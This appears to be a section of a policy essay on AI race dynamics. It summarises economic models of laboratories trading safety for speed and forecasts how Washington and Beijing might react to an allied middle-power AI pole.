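
*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models several equal laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on more capable models. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. Each laboratory therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only part of the danger it creates.

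In Gan's model a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. It is 5.0% with two laboratories and 10.6% with four. A higher threshold means a faster race:

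| Equal laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The levels in this table are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would spend 50%. The increase with each new laboratory also depends on how the model counts danger. In the main version, a new laboratory divides a fixed amount of danger into smaller shares. If each laboratory adds its own danger instead, the threshold falls from 8.3% with three laboratories to about 8.0% with four. The existing laboratories would not need to speed up in that case, although the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

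The assumption that matters most here is that every laboratory in the model has the same computing power. Gan's formula for the prize can also show the effect of a weak newcomer. Suppose three equally advanced laboratories each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and a fourth will arrive 24 months after them. Its odds against each of the others are e^(−0.075 × 24), or about 0.17 to 1, which gives it a 5% chance. The others' chances fall only from 33% to 32%, so they have almost no new commercial reason to hurry.

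*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an older model, leads to a similar conclusion. In it, teams of random ability can give up safety to gain speed. When all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Adding teams makes a disaster more likely because the second team is then more likely to be close behind the leader. Going from two teams to three reduces the average lead by a quarter. But a pole that everyone knew to be in third place or lower would not change Δ, so the leader would take no extra risks.

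*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* builds on that work and finds that information about rivals can reduce or increase danger. Developers compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses when it is too far ahead of safety research and waits until either the research or its rival catches up, while the company behind always races. A pole could end such a pause only by getting close to the leader.

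Experimental evidence points the same way, though it comes from volunteers playing a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when behind and less often when ahead. This result came from exploratory analyses, after the planned comparisons had shown no effect. If developers behave similarly, the pole's staff would be under more pressure to cut corners than its stronger rivals.

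*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by contrast, argues that the risk is greatest with two competitors. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI a stronger competitor, but the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. With more players, a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins, so players are less tempted to loosen restrictions.

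Polborn's result depends on how much the players value winning. If π now stands for the value of victory to the keenest player, and the loss from a catastrophe is set at 1, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)π / [N(N + π)]. Adding a third player to two others lowers this pressure if π is less than 1 and raises it if π is more than 1. An allied pole would therefore calm an American-Chinese race only if both superpowers feared a catastrophe more than they wanted to win. The pole would also have to be a real contender, because the model assumes that all players compete on equal terms.

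*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which Polborn later wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, is less hopeful. It assumes that companies share a fixed pool of resources, and finds that a larger part of the pool goes into speed when there are more companies. An allied pole fits this assumption only partly, because it would compete for existing researchers but also bring new public money. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. Such a project could encourage private companies to be more careful, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. That result depends on competitors believing that the pole will stay cautious, which would be difficult if its governments had founded it to catch up.

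These models suggest that the leaders would accelerate only if a newcomer got close to them. A pole could get close sooner than one would expect from its total spending, because it could concentrate on training. Companies also respond to losing particular sales, as Boeing did when American Airlines turned to Airbus. American laboratories might therefore cut prices or offer versions of their AI models that run in European data centres well before the pole threatened their overall lead.

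### Integrating with American laboratories or building apart

Some proposals for middle powers focus on applying AI or bargaining with the United States rather than on building a rival model. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the United States to dominate the world economy as a result. It advises liberal democracies to help the United States beat China and to use America's need for that help as leverage.

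Leicht has since proposed combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls this kind of integration a recipe for further capture, because European manufacturers would give American laboratories their most valuable knowledge while remaining dependent on them.

Chatham House describes the arguments for and against aligning with a superpower. An aligned country gets advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it, and this can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats. But it has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to accept the superpower's standards and rules.

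Forethought's plan works while the outcome of the race with China is uncertain and the United States still needs its allies. If American developers pulled far ahead, Washington would have less need of allied help at the time when allies most needed access. Allies that integrate would therefore want early guarantees that Washington could not easily withdraw, such as models installed in their own data centres or part-ownership of a laboratory. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no such guarantee.

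Advocates of a separate allied pole have to show that its models would be worth using. If the pole spent tens of billions on models nobody wanted, it would still depend on American ones and might have annoyed Washington. But its models would not have to match the best ones to be useful. If allies lost access to American models, a model one year behind would let hospitals and companies continue with a worse service instead of none. Allied governments could also reject bad terms more easily if they had that alternative.

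Integration gives American companies contracts and data, so Washington would probably take part from the beginning. Beijing would then have more reason to treat the allies as part of an American camp. Building apart would probably please Beijing more and Washington less, at least at first.

Brookings proposes a middle course in which allies work within Pax Silica on supply chains and build their own capacity in models, data and cloud services. Either superpower could weaken this plan by making one member a better offer. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a great power could attach conditions to export approvals and offer exclusive access to AI in exchange for resources or manufacturing capacity. Under Brookings' rules, members would receive shared computing power, models and contracts only while they contributed. They could still work with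 American or Chinese companies, but could not hand over shared assets. A member that left would lose these benefits, although a small member might still leave if offered the best American models.

### Three possible poles

The forecasts in the table are judgements based on the earlier cases and the differences described above. The third pole takes two forms because Beijing would react in nearly opposite ways to military work and to Chinese participation.

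| Type of pole | Washington first | Washington later | Beijing first | Beijing later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial AI on American chips | Allows sales and mostly ignores it | Negotiates over public contracts | Competes on price and courts members separately | Limits key supplies if members exclude Chinese equipment |
| Near-frontier models, with preference in public contracts | Threatens tariffs and presses members separately | Negotiates over contracts, chips and security | Praises its independence and offers cheaper models | Trades with it, or retaliates if it adopts export controls |
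| Military models, without China | Puts conditions on chips, and refuses them for some uses | Negotiates over secrecy and joint use | Criticises it as part of an American bloc | Expands its own military AI and restricts minerals for military users |
| Civilian models, with China as a partner | Refuses chips and presses members to remove China | Negotiates if China leaves | Joins, and spends mostly at home | Continues with its own models |

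**Industrial AI on American chips.** Washington would probably leave participation to Nvidia and other suppliers, and this forecast is fairly secure. The pole would buy American processors and specialise in something its members do well, as Jacob Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, recommends to allies. American companies would lose few existing sales, because they are less established in factories than in offices. Noetra, the Japanese venture that Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans a broad model for the 2028 fiscal year and one for robots in 2030, so serious disputes over contracts might not begin until the end of the decade.

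Washington could react earlier if governments extended the preference from power grids and railways to ordinary cloud services. It could also react because of an unrelated dispute, since President Trump has already threatened to restrict chip supplies over digital taxes. Long-term chip contracts and open bidding for general computing would reduce both risks.

Beijing would have more to lose. China had about 2 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, and AI-powered robots are central to its current five-year plan. Chinese companies would therefore keep expanding with or without a pole, so it would be hard to attribute their progress to the pole. If members barred Chinese control systems from ports, hospitals and power grids, Beijing could delay licences for the rare-earth magnets that robot motors need. It would have less reason to do so if Chinese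 companies could still sell ordinary factory robots in those countries.

A pole that built near-frontier models and gave them preference in public contracts would combine a rival product with a closed market, the two things most likely to provoke Washington. American officials would probably start with tariffs, which they have threatened repeatedly in similar disputes and which do not cost Nvidia any sales. They would put the most pressure on Canada, Japan or South Korea, and might offer one of them early access to American models if it stayed out of the pole. If the threats failed, Washington could add conditions to chip licences.

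Bargaining would make sense once the pole's members had signed a treaty, committed the money and found customers. The members could, for example, open part of their public market to American companies in return for multi-year chip licences. Bargaining would start sooner if the Netherlands and South Korea belonged to the pole and Washington worried about its own supplies. It would start later, or not at all, if members argued over funding or if American models were improving so fast that delay alone could make the pole's work obsolete.

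This pole is also the most likely to make American laboratories speed up. They would first lower prices and offer locally controlled versions of their models. They would need a stronger reason to speed up their schedule for new models, such as losing a major government customer.

The pole might not be able to satisfy both Beijing and Washington. Beijing's reaction would depend partly on whether the pole published its models' parameters. If it did, Chinese developers could study and reuse them, which would give Beijing a reason to approve. Washington would object for the same reason. If the pole kept its models closed and adopted joint export controls, it would reassure American officials, but China could respond by restricting metals or chips.

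The US reaction to a military model would depend more on the model's purpose than on whether it was labelled military. The Trump administration has urged Europeans to spend more on defence, so it would have little reason to stop a model for logistics or air defence that worked with NATO systems. A model for offensive cyberattacks or independent nuclear planning would be closer to the case of the French computers, and Washington would probably refuse chips for it. It might relent if the members showed they could succeed anyway, or if a war made allied capabilities more valuable. Poor security would make it less likely to relent, particularly if someone stole a model and passed it to China.

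Beijing would probably respond to a military pole mainly by spending more on its own forces, as great powers usually have when facing military rivals. It already treats American military users differently from civilian ones in its restrictions on minerals, and it could do the same with the pole's members. If the pole clearly limited itself to defensive uses, Beijing might soften its language, but the limit would be hard to verify.

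The American response would be easiest to predict if the pole included China. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips largely to keep them from helping Chinese AI, so it would be unlikely to license them for a laboratory with Chinese partners. The members could use Chinese chips instead, but they would then depend on China rather than the United States, and some would probably leave before that happened. Removing China later could reopen talks with Washington, as China's exclusion from Galileo's governing body removed an American worry, but Beijing would resent it.

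China would have good reasons to join if the allies invited it. It would gain influence over the project, might divide the American camp, and could keep working on its own models. Cooperation with China might survive American opposition if the pole worked with Chinese researchers only on safety tests and kept its chips and model parameters out of their reach. Washington could find this harder to object to because the United States opened its own dialogue on AI with China in September 2026.
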